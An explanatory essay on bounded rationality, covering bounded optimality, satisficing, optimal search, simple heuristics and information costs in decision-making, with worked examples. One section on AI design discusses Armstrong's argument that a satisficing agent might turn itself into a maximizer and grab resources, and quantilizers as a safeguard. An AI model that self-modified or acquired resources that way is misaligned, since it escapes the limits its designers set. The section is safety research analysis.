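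Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. When about six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network. The sequence needed no extra hardware, so a sorter that used only one network did worse than its hardware allowed. The advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular.

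With a deadline known in advance, the machine should run only one procedure, the best of those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second costs a fixed amount c, it should run the procedure with the highest value of

quality − c × running time.

In the version of the example where the quick procedure has a quality of 0.4, suppose each second subtracts 0.05 from a procedure's value. The three procedures then have values of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slowest is best. If each second subtracts 0.08, the values are 0.24, 0.1 and 0.14, and the machine should use the quickest.

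The harm from delay can also change while an agent is thinking. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) considers a computer that helps treat an intensive-care patient who has trouble breathing. The computer must estimate the probability of a condition whose treatment is costly. It can use random sampling, which starts slowly but becomes very precise, or a simplified model that gives a useful answer sooner but improves less afterwards. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as the patient waits. The product rises while the gain in precision outweighs the harm from delay, then falls, and the computer should stop at the peak.

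In Horvitz's illustration, sampling has the higher peak at first. If the patient's oxygen supply becomes critical, the factor falls faster and the simplified model becomes the better choice. Under severe time pressure, a stored rule that needs almost no computation may be better than either. Horvitz was already using "bounded optimality" to mean choosing the available reasoning method with the highest net value. Russell and Subramanian later applied the term to whole programs.

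### Optimal up to a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality is difficult to achieve on a realistic machine. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes, and a small change in the computer's speed might change the answer. They therefore define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. They model it on how computer scientists compare algorithms, where one that always takes twice as long as another counts as equally efficient.

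A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for some fixed number k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. This has to hold in the worst case for all sufficiently complex environments. Formally, for some k and n₀,

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n) for every program l′ and every n > n₀,

where V* is a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n and kM is the faster machine.

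This weaker standard lets one program serve many deadlines. The program runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. In the original example, it would run nothing, then the two-second procedure twice, then the seven-second one. On a machine four times faster, it reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The original machine, running the first two procedures in order, reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7.

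A speed-up of four is always enough for this construction if the individual programs are exactly optimal. Suppose the best program for some deadline acts after t seconds. The first doubled deadline of at least t seconds is less than 2t seconds. All the runs up to and including that one take less than twice as long as that run alone, so they take less than 4t seconds in total.

Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the property is useful only if k is modest. A program that would play well on a machine four times as fast may still lose a tournament game on time with the machine it has. The property is therefore better evidence that a program's design is sound than that the program performs well on its current machine.

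### Deliberating about deliberation

The statistician I. J. Good called perfect rationality "type I" and proposed a "type II", "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A problem raised by Leonard Savage, and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, shows why something like this is needed. The standard theory requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to calculate that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. If the prize is 10 and the calculation costs 12, calculating loses 2, whereas a random guess earns 1 on average, so a type II agent guesses.

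But to know that the calculation costs 12, the agent has to make an estimate, which also takes effort. Deciding whether to make the estimate takes effort too. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes how, whenever an agent adds a level of reasoning about the resources used by the level below, the new level uses resources of its own. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could first choose a method for deciding, and before that a method for choosing the method. People do stop somewhere, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, takes the problem to be explaining what makes it rational to stop.

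The higher levels are not necessarily easier than the original problem. Suppose an agent has several problems to solve, a limited time for all of them, and algorithms whose answers improve the longer they run. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that dividing the time among the problems is NP-complete. No known method solves every such case without the work growing extremely fast as the number of problems increases, so an agent could use up all its time deciding how to divide it.

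Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, accepts the regress, continues it beyond every finite level, and argues that the result is a consistent model of an agent that chooses what it perceives as the best option. Thorstad objects that an agent with limited computation hardly faces a decision problem with infinitely many levels. Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and satisficing, which means taking an option that meets a preset standard. Thorstad replies that the standard has to come from somewhere, and people often deliberate about that too. Horvitz says in a footnote that designers will have to use experience or rules of thumb to limit the effort spent on higher levels. Mongin, in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, examines the regress as part of a challenge to the common view that whoever optimizes is rational.

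Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimizing the agent's whole program. A program includes all the deliberation the agent will ever do, and its value already reflects the time this deliberation takes. In Savage's case, one program always guesses when the digit is beyond the hundredth place. Another first estimates how long the calculation would take, and spends time making the estimate. A third deliberates about whether to make the estimate. All three belong to the same finite set of programs, so some program in the set has the highest value. The agent never compares them, because it only runs the program it has.

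A designer, evolution or a training process still has to find that program. A designer's time is limited too, so she can reasonably ask how long to keep looking. The best program is well defined even if nobody has found it, just as the shortest route between two cities is, so the definition isn't circular. But "run the best program" is not usable advice for an agent that can't identify that program.

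Approximate answers can be good enough, however. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that learns its decision procedures from experience. Suppose each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the machine's estimates of quality are within δ of the truth. If the machine builds the program with the highest estimated quality, that program is at most ε + 2δ worse than the bounded-optimal one. The δ counts twice because the machine may overrate the program it picks and underrate a better one. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. These guarantees are probabilistic, since a learner can get unrepresentative examples.

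### Good policies that take worse actions

For an agent facing a single decision in a single situation, Russell and Subramanian note that Good's standard and theirs coincide. The two differ when one program has to serve in many situations. Suppose an agent faces two equally likely situations and has three actions, with these values:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action x | 10 | 0 |
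| Action y | 0 | 10 |
| Action z | 8 | 8 |

If the agent's machine is too simple to tell the situations apart, the agent has to use the same policy in both. Always taking x or always taking y is worth 5 on average, and always taking z is worth 8. The best feasible policy is therefore to always take z, even though z is not the best action in either situation. The loss of 2 is entirely systematic. Always taking z is also best if the machine can tell the situations apart but the computation reduces the payoff by 3, because taking the best action in each situation would then give the agent only 7.

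An unlimited agent can find the best policy by finding the best action in each situation separately, a principle that researchers express with the Bellman equation. *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality* argues that the principle fails for agents with limited computation, so that only a whole policy can be boundedly rational and never a single action. Its example uses a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. The agent sees a scrambled string of 512 bits and has to guess how often the digit e appears in the original, written as 128 digits in base 16. Each digit has one chance in sixteen of being an e, so a policy of always answering 8 is probably close to the best that any feasible program can do. (The post gives 32, but that divides the number of bits by sixteen instead of the number of digits.)

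For one string, the correct answer is 10. The agent could have given that answer, and a perfectly rational agent would have, because the scrambled string and the hash function contain the information it needs. A program could store this one exception, but there are too many strings to store a useful fraction of them. One reader of the post pointed out that several originals may produce the same scrambled string, which leaves "the original" undefined. A scrambling function that gives every original a different result would avoid this.

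People disagree about whether to call the individual action rational. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Suppose that a person loses 1 point for checking an answer and 10 points for a wrong answer, and that her quick answers are wrong one time in twenty. If she can't tell which answers need checking, she loses 1 point per question by checking all of them and an average of 0.5 points by checking none. Her best policy is to trust her quick answers, even though she will get this puzzle wrong every time she meets it.

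Herbert Simon held that behaviour is rational, in the sense that matters here, if it results from appropriate deliberation. By that standard her answer is rational. Thorstad prefers to judge the policy and the answer separately. On his view, she was right to trust her quick answers in general, but saying ten cents was still irrational. This better explains why people withdraw the answer when shown the error, instead of defending it as the product of a good method. On both views, she loses 10 on this question and had no better policy available.

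### The charge that every agent is optimal

Bounded optimality appears to have a loophole, because every agent is bounded-optimal for some machine in some environment. Saying this about an agent therefore tells us nothing about it. For any program, we can describe a machine that can run only that program, and the program is bounded-optimal for that machine because there are no alternatives. For example, a chess program that resigns on the first move is optimal for a machine that can only resign. We can also choose an environment that suits the program. A sorter that sends every letter to bin 7 is optimal if every letter belongs there.

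This matters because researchers do not always know the machine beforehand. A common method in economics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Milton Friedman, is to model people as if they were solving an optimization problem under constraints, without claiming that they actually do. If a researcher adjusts the constraints until the model matches people's choices, the match is not evidence that people choose optimally, because some set of constraints would have matched almost any choices.

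The standard reply is that researchers have to measure the bounds separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. This is easy for a computer, whose speed and memory are on its specification sheet. A claim of bounded optimality can then be false, as it would be for the single network in the simulated mail sorter, which did worse than a sequence that the same hardware could run. With people or animals, a researcher can measure a limit in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another, or she can change the limit. For example, an agent with the three procedures above should use the five-second one if it knows it has six seconds, and the seven-second one if it knows it has eight. If it doesn't switch, it is not optimal for that machine. The researcher also has to establish what environment the agent faces, because otherwise she can explain away the failure by assuming a different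 one.

The reply is correct but hard to apply to brains. Musslick and Masís write in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* that cognitive scientists disagree about the bounds of human cognition. People cannot follow two conversations at once, although their brains have billions of neurons working in parallel. Some theories attribute such limits to the energy that thinking uses, but meta-analyses have not supported them. A general shortage of capacity also does not explain why people recognize faces effortlessly but struggle with two-digit arithmetic.

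Musslick and Masís suggest that some bounds themselves result from a trade-off. If two tasks use the same neural representation, the brain can learn both faster but cannot do both at once without interference. Learning language quickly is probably worth more than following two conversations at once, so one shared system for language may be efficient. In that case, the inability to follow both conversations is a consequence of a good design, and a researcher who treats it as a fixed limit misses the trade-off that explains it.

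Agents can also change some of their bounds. Practice makes a task more automatic and reduces its interference with other tasks. People can remember more by grouping visual features together, although they then recall each one less precisely. Musslick and Masís write the bounds at the next moment as

B(t+1) = L(c(t), B(t), E),

where c(t) is the computation that the agent carries out now, B(t) its present bounds, E the environment and L a function that describes learning. An agent's present choices therefore affect which programs it will be able to run later.

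This can make a good choice look like a mistake. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per round, and spending one round on practice gives no reward but raises the reward to 1.5 in all later rounds. Over ten rounds, an agent that practises first gets 13.5 and one that never practises gets 10. An observer who assumed the agent's bounds were fixed would think it had wasted the first round. Musslick and Masís cite a study in which rats gave up immediate rewards to learn faster.

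It also gives the loophole a new form, because a researcher can now explain any wasted effort as an investment in future ability. To rule this out, she also has to measure the learning function, for example by recording how quickly the agent improves with practice. In the example above, the agent earns more by practising only if more than three rounds remain. If it practises with two rounds left, it earns 1.5 instead of 2, so practising then is not optimal even though the agent can learn.

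## Settling for good enough

An agent that cannot identify the best action, let alone the best program for its machine, still has to act. Herbert Simon proposed that people in this position satisfice, searching until an option meets a preset standard and then taking it. Psychologists call such a standard an aspiration level.

### Standards that rise and fall

The standard theory of choice requires an agent to assign a definite value to every possible outcome and to know how likely each action is to produce it. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, found no evidence that people can or do make these calculations in complex situations. He first simplified the theory by giving outcomes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard any offer of $15,000 or more as satisfactory and accept the first such offer.

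One objection to rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, so the seller has to answer the first before she sees the second. The two ratings may also be a good enough approximation if the extra money matters little to her.

Settling for a good enough move greatly reduces the work of choosing one in chess. Eight moves by each side can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Instead of checking them all, a player can pick out some clearly winning positions and look for a move that leads to one of them whatever the opponent does. When Simon tried this kind of search on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

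A standard can also have several parts. Someone comparing jobs may insist on a minimum salary and a tolerable climate without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The classical theory requires that exchange rate because it ranks every pair of jobs.

With experience, an agent raises its standard if satisfactory options are easy to find. If they are hard to find, it can lower the standard until an option meets it, or keep the standard and widen the set of options it considers. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening the search.

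In a second paper, published in 1956, Simon turned to the agent's surroundings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts their structure among the most important factors in Simon's account of bounded rationality. Simon's organism searches a maze for the means to satisfy several needs that have no common measure. A simpler case with one need shows why it can manage without optimizing. Suppose an animal has a 5% chance of finding food at each step and can store enough energy for 100 steps. The probability that it starves before its next meal is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it can store enough for 200 steps, the probability is about 0.004%, and a cleverer search could hardly improve on that. In his autobiography, quoted in the post *Simon's Models of My Life*, Simon remarks that natural selection predicts only that survivors are fitter than their losing competitors. They do not have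 to be the fittest possible.

### Two ways to simplify

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) distinguished two ways to satisfice. A decision maker can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory option for a more realistic one. Poker programs that solve a smaller game take the first approach, as did a method Simon helped develop for planning a factory's production. The method assumed that all costs were quadratic, so a linear formula gave the best plan, and the planner needed only expected sales, not the whole probability distribution.

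Simon held that neither optimizing a simplified problem nor finding a good-enough solution to a more realistic one is better in general. For example, suppose a shop has to order stock for a day when demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 9. One manager simplifies the problem by treating the two costs as equal. She orders 50 units, which is optimal for the simplified problem, but her expected cost under the true costs is 125. Another manager takes into account that shortages cost more but doesn't optimize. She raises her order ten units at a time until the probability of running out is no more than 20%, and stops at 80. Her expected cost is 50, close to the minimum of 45, which an order of 90 would achieve.

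If both costs really had been 1, ordering 50 would have cost 25 on average and ordering 80 would have cost 34. Which manager does better depends on whether the simplification leaves out something important, and the managers may not know this in advance.

### When optimal search looks like satisficing

An agent can also optimize how much it searches. In 1961 the economist George Stigler analysed the purchase of a used car by setting the cost of further search equal to its expected return. If an agent applies this principle while examining options one at a time, it may stop at the first option above a threshold, as a satisficer does.

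Suppose that options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that each look costs 0.02, and that there are always more options to look at. If the agent has found an option worth r, another look improves on it by an average of

∫ᵣ¹ (x − r) dx = (1 − r)²/2.

The expected gain from another look equals its cost of 0.02 when the best option so far is worth 0.8, so the optimal rule is to accept anything above 0.8. One option in five is good enough, so the agent takes five looks on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The option it accepts is worth 0.9 on average, so it nets 0.8.

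In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon showed that the best acceptance price for a house is the expected value of not selling today and continuing to search optimally, which is why the net value equals the threshold. Accepting an offer is better than continuing only if the offer is above that price.

| Standard | Average looks | Average value accepted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.710 |
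| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.783 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

An agent with a roughly correct standard loses little, and it is safer to set the standard slightly too low than slightly too high. An observer could not tell the optimizer from a satisficer with a standard of 0.8. Both might reject an option worth 0.78, accept the next one at 0.83 and never see the options after it.

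An optimizing agent may also lower its standards over time, so falling standards don't show that an agent is settling for good enough. Suppose a seller has three days left and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. On the last day she has to take whatever she is offered, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day she should accept anything above $15,000, so if she reaches that day she can expect to get $16,250 on average. On the first day she should therefore accept only offers above $16,250. Her minimum price falls as the deadline approaches, even though she is optimizing throughout.

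Satisficing differs from optimizing in how the agent sets its standard. Simon noted that a seller needs almost complete information about the distribution of future offers to compute the optimal price. A satisficing seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

This can work surprisingly well. In the example with values from 0 to 1, suppose an agent starts with a standard of 0.95 and lowers it by 0.05 after every rejection. It nets about 0.76 on average, against 0.8 for the optimal rule, without using the distribution or the cost of a look. But its starting standard happens to suit these options. If their values ran only from 0 to 0.5, the agent would reject the first ten options whatever they were and could net at most 0.28, while an optimizer who knew the distribution would average about 0.36.

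The two kinds of agent also respond differently to new information. Suppose each look starts to subtract 0.08 from the payoff instead of 0.02, and both agents learn of this immediately. The optimizer lowers its threshold to 0.6 and nets 0.6. A satisficer that keeps its standard at 0.8 nets only 0.5 until experience changes the standard. After ten poor options in a row, a satisficer lowers its standard, but an optimizer that already knows the distribution keeps its threshold. An optimizer that is still learning the distribution would lower its threshold too, so a run of poor options distinguishes the two kinds of agent only if the researcher controls what the agent knows. Simon allowed that adapting standards might be equivalent to optimal search in the long run.

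### The first acceptable option

A satisficing agent uses its goal to decide which options are acceptable, then takes the first acceptable one it finds, even if another would serve the goal better. Suppose a tenant will accept any flat worth at least 0.8 to her, and three flats are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 0.99. She takes whichever she sees first. If the order is random, she gets 0.9 on average, 0.09 less than the best flat is worth. If a letting agent always shows her the 0.81 flat first, she gets 0.18 less than the best flat is worth every time, so the shortfall is systematic.

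Whether this counts as a loss from computation depends on what information she had access to. If she had no way to learn about the other flats before answering, she lacked information, and taking the first may have been her best choice. If descriptions of all three were on her desk and she stopped reading after the first, the loss is computational. Chess players are in the second situation, because the board shows them all the information they need.

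The order in which an agent examines its options is often hard to predict. Simon observed that a chess player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate. If several moves force mate, an observer cannot easily say which one the player will choose, because no theory predicts the order in which she examines them. This is less of a problem with offers for a house, which arrive in an order that others can record.

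Someone who infers an agent's goal from its choices may get it wrong even after seeing many of them. A tenant who always views the nearest flat first and takes the first one that is good enough will tend to live close by, so an observer might conclude that she cares about distance even if she doesn't.

### Knowingly taking the worse option

The satisficers described so far stop searching because they do not know whether something better is available, or because finding out would take too much effort. The philosopher Michael Slote defends the stronger claim that a rational person may turn down an option they know is better. In his example, someone who has had a good lunch would enjoy a snack from a nearby refrigerator but declines it because they are fine as they are.

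Critics reply that if such a person has a reason to decline, such as valuing moderation or not wanting to get up, then declining is the better option for him all things considered. If he has no such reason, it is unclear what makes his choice rational. The problem is more obvious with money. A seller who already has offers of $16,000 and $25,000, on identical terms, saves no searching by taking the lower one, and "$16,000 is enough" does not explain why she would refuse the other $9,000.

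James Dreier, one of the critics in Michael Byron's 2004 collection *Satisficing and Maximizing*, holds that satisficing makes sense in ethics but not in rational choice. One argument for this distinction is that a person may have nonmoral reasons for doing less than the morally best thing, such as wanting an evening at home. Rational choice is supposed to take account of all her reasons, which leaves none to justify settling for less.

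Slote's defenders can answer that a person can have a reason to take something without being required to take it. The snack would be pleasant, so accepting it is sensible, but nobody has to pursue every available pleasure. This fits how people talk about snacks, but it does not explain why the same permission seems absurd for the seller, unless the snack's benefit is too small to matter. In that case, the critics can say that the two options were nearly equal.

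Satisficing is easier to defend when no option is best. If a genie offered a person any number of healthy years, any number she named would be worse than a larger one. A rule against knowingly taking the worse option would forbid every answer, so she has to settle for some number. This defense doesn't apply to the person with the snack, who has only two options.

Some goals also have a ceiling. A host who wants a chair for each of ten guests gains nothing from an eleventh, so stopping at ten fully serves his goal. If an agent instead knowingly chooses an option that is worse by its own goal, the case resembles weakness of will, except that Slote's diner does not judge that he ought to have the snack.

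### Simple rules when information is poor

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that a simple rule that ignores some information can save effort and also predict better than a rule that uses all of it. In their view, called ecological rationality, how well a rule works depends on the environment.

Suppose the true quality of a town's restaurants varies around a known average with a variance of 1, and the rating from each visit varies around the restaurant's true quality with a variance of 4. One rule predicts the town average for every restaurant, whatever its ratings. Another predicts each restaurant's own average rating, which fits the data as closely as possible. The table gives the mean squared errors of both rules and of the best weighted average of their predictions.

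| Visits per restaurant | Town average | Own average rating | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

With two visits per restaurant, the rule that ignores the ratings has half the error of the rule that fits them. Its predictions are biased for individual restaurants but have no variance, while the other rule overrates restaurants that happened to be visited on good evenings. With twenty visits, the rule that fits the ratings has the smaller error. The simple rule is therefore better when data are scarce, when they are noisy, and when the differences it ignores are small.

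In the last column, an agent that knows both variances does better than either rule at every number of visits, because it can weight the two predictions correctly. The simple rule beats an optimizer that fits the sample, but not one that knows how the environment works and has time to use that knowledge. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often real agents have such knowledge. Someone who has visited each restaurant only twice would also struggle to estimate the variances.

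Gigerenzer's best-known rule, take-the-best, chooses between options by checking one clue at a time. To judge which of two cities is larger, it starts with the most reliable clue and decides on the first one that favours one city over the other. Suppose there are three clues and the correct weights are 4, 2 and 1. Take-the-best then always agrees with the weighted total, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the rule errs whenever the first clue favours one city and the other two favour its rival, because 3 + 2 is more than 4. An agent that uses take-the-best in such an environment therefore has a systematic gap between its choices and its goals.

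### Artificial agents designed to settle

Some researchers have asked whether satisficing would make artificial agents safer, since an agent that accepts a good enough result might not take extreme measures to get more. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that it would not reliably do so. Suppose an agent will accept any plan with an expected yield of at least 20 paperclips. One available plan is to turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer's expected yield is at least as high as a satisficer's, so this plan meets the standard if any available plan does, and the agent's goal gives it no reason to reject the change.

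The title claims more than this argument shows, because the agent has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer either. One reader objected that a satisficer's choice depends on the order it encounters its options in, but granted that Armstrong's conclusion still follows if easier options come first and becoming a maximizer is easy.

A designer could instead have the agent maximize a utility function that equals 1 if it has at least 20 paperclips and 0 otherwise. This agent would prefer a guaranteed 20 paperclips to a 90% chance of a trillion. But it is still a maximizer, so if its probability of success is 99%, it has a reason to use whatever resources it can to reach 99.9%.

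*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an agent that aims for a target expected value of some variable instead of maximizing it. If one action yields 5 and another yields 50, an agent with a target of 20 takes the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Getting 50 for certain would miss the target, so the agent has a reason not to turn itself into a maximizer with certainty. However, if the action that yields 50 is to build a maximizer, the agent still takes it with probability 1/3 unless its design restricts it further.

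Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the optimization itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a quantilizer, needs a base distribution over actions, such as how often a human trader would take each one. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution and picks at random from that part. Writing B(a) for an action's probability under the base distribution, the quantilizer's probability is

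Q(a) = B(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

(An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. So for any cost c that is never negative, including one the designers did not think of,

expected c under Q ≤ (expected c under B)/q.

If human traders would take a market-crashing action one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most one time in 10,000, while a maximizer takes it every time if that action makes the most money. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that no other method achieves higher expected utility for a given cap on how much more likely any action may become.

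A stronger guarantee means lower average utility. If utilities under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the quantilizer's average utility is 1 − q/2. With q = 0.2, it averages 0.9 and multiplies the expected cost by at most 5. With q = 0.01, it averages 0.995, but the multiplier can be as high as 100. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution, so if human traders regularly did something disastrous, the quantilizer might too.

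A satisficer that draws actions at random from the base distribution and takes the first one in the top fifth chooses each action with the same probability as a quantilizer with q = 0.2. The quantilizer's guarantee comes from these random draws. A satisficer with the same standard that considers the most extreme actions first has no such guarantee, because it may take one of them every time.

The limit can weaken when an agent makes choices in sequence. If it quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it would be without quantilizing. Quantilizing whole policies avoids this, but there are far more policies than single actions. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, under an assumption about how costs at different steps are related.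 Its algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing in this setting is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

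## The cost of fitting actions to circumstances

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions and moves probability towards the better ones, up to a cap that its designer sets. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent that also starts from default probabilities but is limited by the computation that deliberation takes. Every change to its defaults uses computation, so it changes them only as far as the improvement justifies.

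### Departing from a default

Ortega and Braun derive the cost from three assumptions. The cost of making an event certain depends only on how probable the event was, less probable events cost more, and the costs add up if the agent makes the event certain in two steps. Only a logarithm has these properties, so settling on an action with default probability p costs an amount proportional to −log p. An action with a default probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a default probability of 1/8 costs three.

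Usually the agent makes some actions more likely without settling on one. Write p₀(x) for the default probability of action x, p(x) for its new probability and U(x) for its value. The agent chooses the new probabilities to maximize

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is expected utility and the second is the information penalty. The penalty matters less as β increases, so an agent with a large β can move far from its defaults.

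Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, the agent can raise one only by lowering another. At the optimum no such shift helps, which means that

U(x) − (1/β)(log[p(x)/p₀(x)] + 1)

has the same value for every action. Rearranging gives the choice rule:

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) over all actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Consider a commuter who cycles on 80% of days and takes the bus on 20%. On a rainy morning, the bus is worth 1 more to her than the bicycle. If β is 0, she keeps to her default and takes the bus with probability 20%. The probability rises to 40% if β is 1, 65% if β is 2, and 97% if β is 5. Her habit still affects her choice when she knows it is raining. If she normally used both equally often, she would take the bus with probability 88% at a β of 2, rather than 65%.

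As β grows, the agent approaches perfect rationality, except that it never takes an action with a default probability of zero, however good the action is, because the rule multiplies by the default probability. When all the default probabilities are equal, the rule reduces to the noisy-choice model that researchers often use to infer goals from behaviour.

### Policy complexity

The rule leaves open where the defaults come from. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, ask which defaults would serve an agent best if it had to use the same ones in every situation. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s, π(a|s) the probability that the agent takes action a in it, and P(a) how often the agent takes action a overall. If the defaults are q(a), the average information cost is

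I(S;A) + Σ P(a) log[P(a)/q(a)].

The second term is never negative, and it is zero when q(a) equals P(a). The best defaults are therefore the agent's own overall frequencies of action, or in ordinary language its habits. What remains is

I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log₂[π(a|s)/P(a)],

with the outer sum over situations and the inner one over actions. This is the mutual information between situations and actions, and researchers call it policy complexity. It is the number of bits that someone who saw only the agent's action would learn, on average, about the situation. An agent that always does the same thing has a policy complexity of zero, and so does one that tosses a coin every time.

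Take an agent with two situations and two actions, which gets a reward of 1 for the action that matches the situation and nothing for the other. If the situations are equally common and the agent is right with probability r in both, its policy complexity is 1 − H(r), where

H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

With no information, the agent chooses correctly half the time. A tenth of a bit raises this to 68% and half a bit to 89%, but choosing correctly every time requires a full bit. The second half-bit therefore adds only 11 percentage points. The errors are split equally between the two actions, so the agent is unreliable but not biased toward either one.

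The errors become lopsided when one situation is rarer than the other. Suppose the rarer situation has probability 0.2. For each error rate D up to 0.2, we find the best policy by applying the choice rule in both situations and requiring the defaults to equal the resulting frequencies. That policy needs H(0.2) − H(D) bits and takes the rarer action with frequency (0.2 − D)/(1 − 2D).

| Bits available | Correct overall | Use of the rarer action | Correct in the rarer situation |
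|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 7% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 11% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 94% | 16% | 75% |
| 0.72 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

With 0.2 bits, the agent takes the rarer action about 11% of the time, although that action is right 20% of the time. It acts correctly more than 98% of the time in the common situation and less than half the time in the rare one. About nine in ten of its errors are cases where it takes the habitual action in the rare situation. An observer who didn't know about the limit might mistake this systematic gap for a dislike of the rarer action, even though the agent values a correct match equally in both situations.

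The bias also lets the agent earn its reward with less information. An agent that erred 12% of the time in each situation would earn the same reward and use the rarer action 27% of the time, but its policy would need 0.32 bits. The biased agent needs over a third less because it concentrates its errors in the rare situation.

### Choosing to ignore the situation

Economists study the same trade-off as rational inattention, in which a decision maker weighs the benefit of finding out more against the attention it takes. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) cites work by Sims from 2003 among the economic models of this type. Suppose the agent in the table can buy any amount of information at a fixed price per bit. If the price is 0.5 or more, it should buy none and always take the common action, because information would improve its choices by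 too little to cover the price. When the two situations are equally common, however, the agent should always buy a little, because the first small fraction of a bit improves the choice a great deal.

An agent that finds it hard to tell two situations apart may do best to take a compromise action in both. Genewein and Braun show how this depends on the penalty for using information. Their agent faces two equally likely tasks. Each task has a best action, worth 1 in that task and 0 in the other, and a compromise action is worth 0.7 in both. The agent switches abruptly from the best actions to the compromise when the penalty reaches about 0.38 per bit (1/β ≈ 0.55).

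### People pressing keys

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested whether people show the predicted bias towards habitual actions. "Policy compression" is their term for saving information by making a policy depend less on the situation. They recruited 200 people online, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three images. Each person did three tasks, and each task had two versions for comparison.

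In one task, each image had its own best key, and the other two keys were equally poor. When the images appeared equally often, people showed no preference between the poor keys. When one image appeared three times as often as each of the others, people who got a rarer image wrong tended to press the common image's best key. The effect was small. Lai and Gershman report a Cohen's d (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people) of 0.25 for one rarer image and 0.15 for the other.

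The second task changed the keys instead of the frequencies. In one version, one key was right for all three images, but two of the images each had another key that was equally good. People preferred the shared key for both of those images (d = 0.31 and 0.34), although it earned them no extra reward. Learning models with no penalty for using information, including one with limited working memory, predict no such preference.

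In the third task, Lai and Gershman cut the time to answer from two seconds to one. Two of the three images shared a best key. Under time pressure, policy complexity fell (d = 0.50), and people pressed the shared key more often for the image it didn't suit (d = 0.32). Their use of the corresponding wrong key for the other two images did not change significantly. If haste had simply made people's choices more random, these errors should have increased for all three images.

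The experiments are good evidence that people are biased towards frequent actions, but weaker evidence that they trade off reward and information optimally. In the second task, pressing the shared key every time would have earned the maximum reward with zero bits of policy complexity, yet policy complexity was only slightly lower in that version (d = 0.20). This may be partly because people first had to discover the shared key. Most participants also earned less than the best possible reward for their policy complexity, and Lai and Gershman acknowledge that other causes of repetition, such as motor habits, may have played a role.

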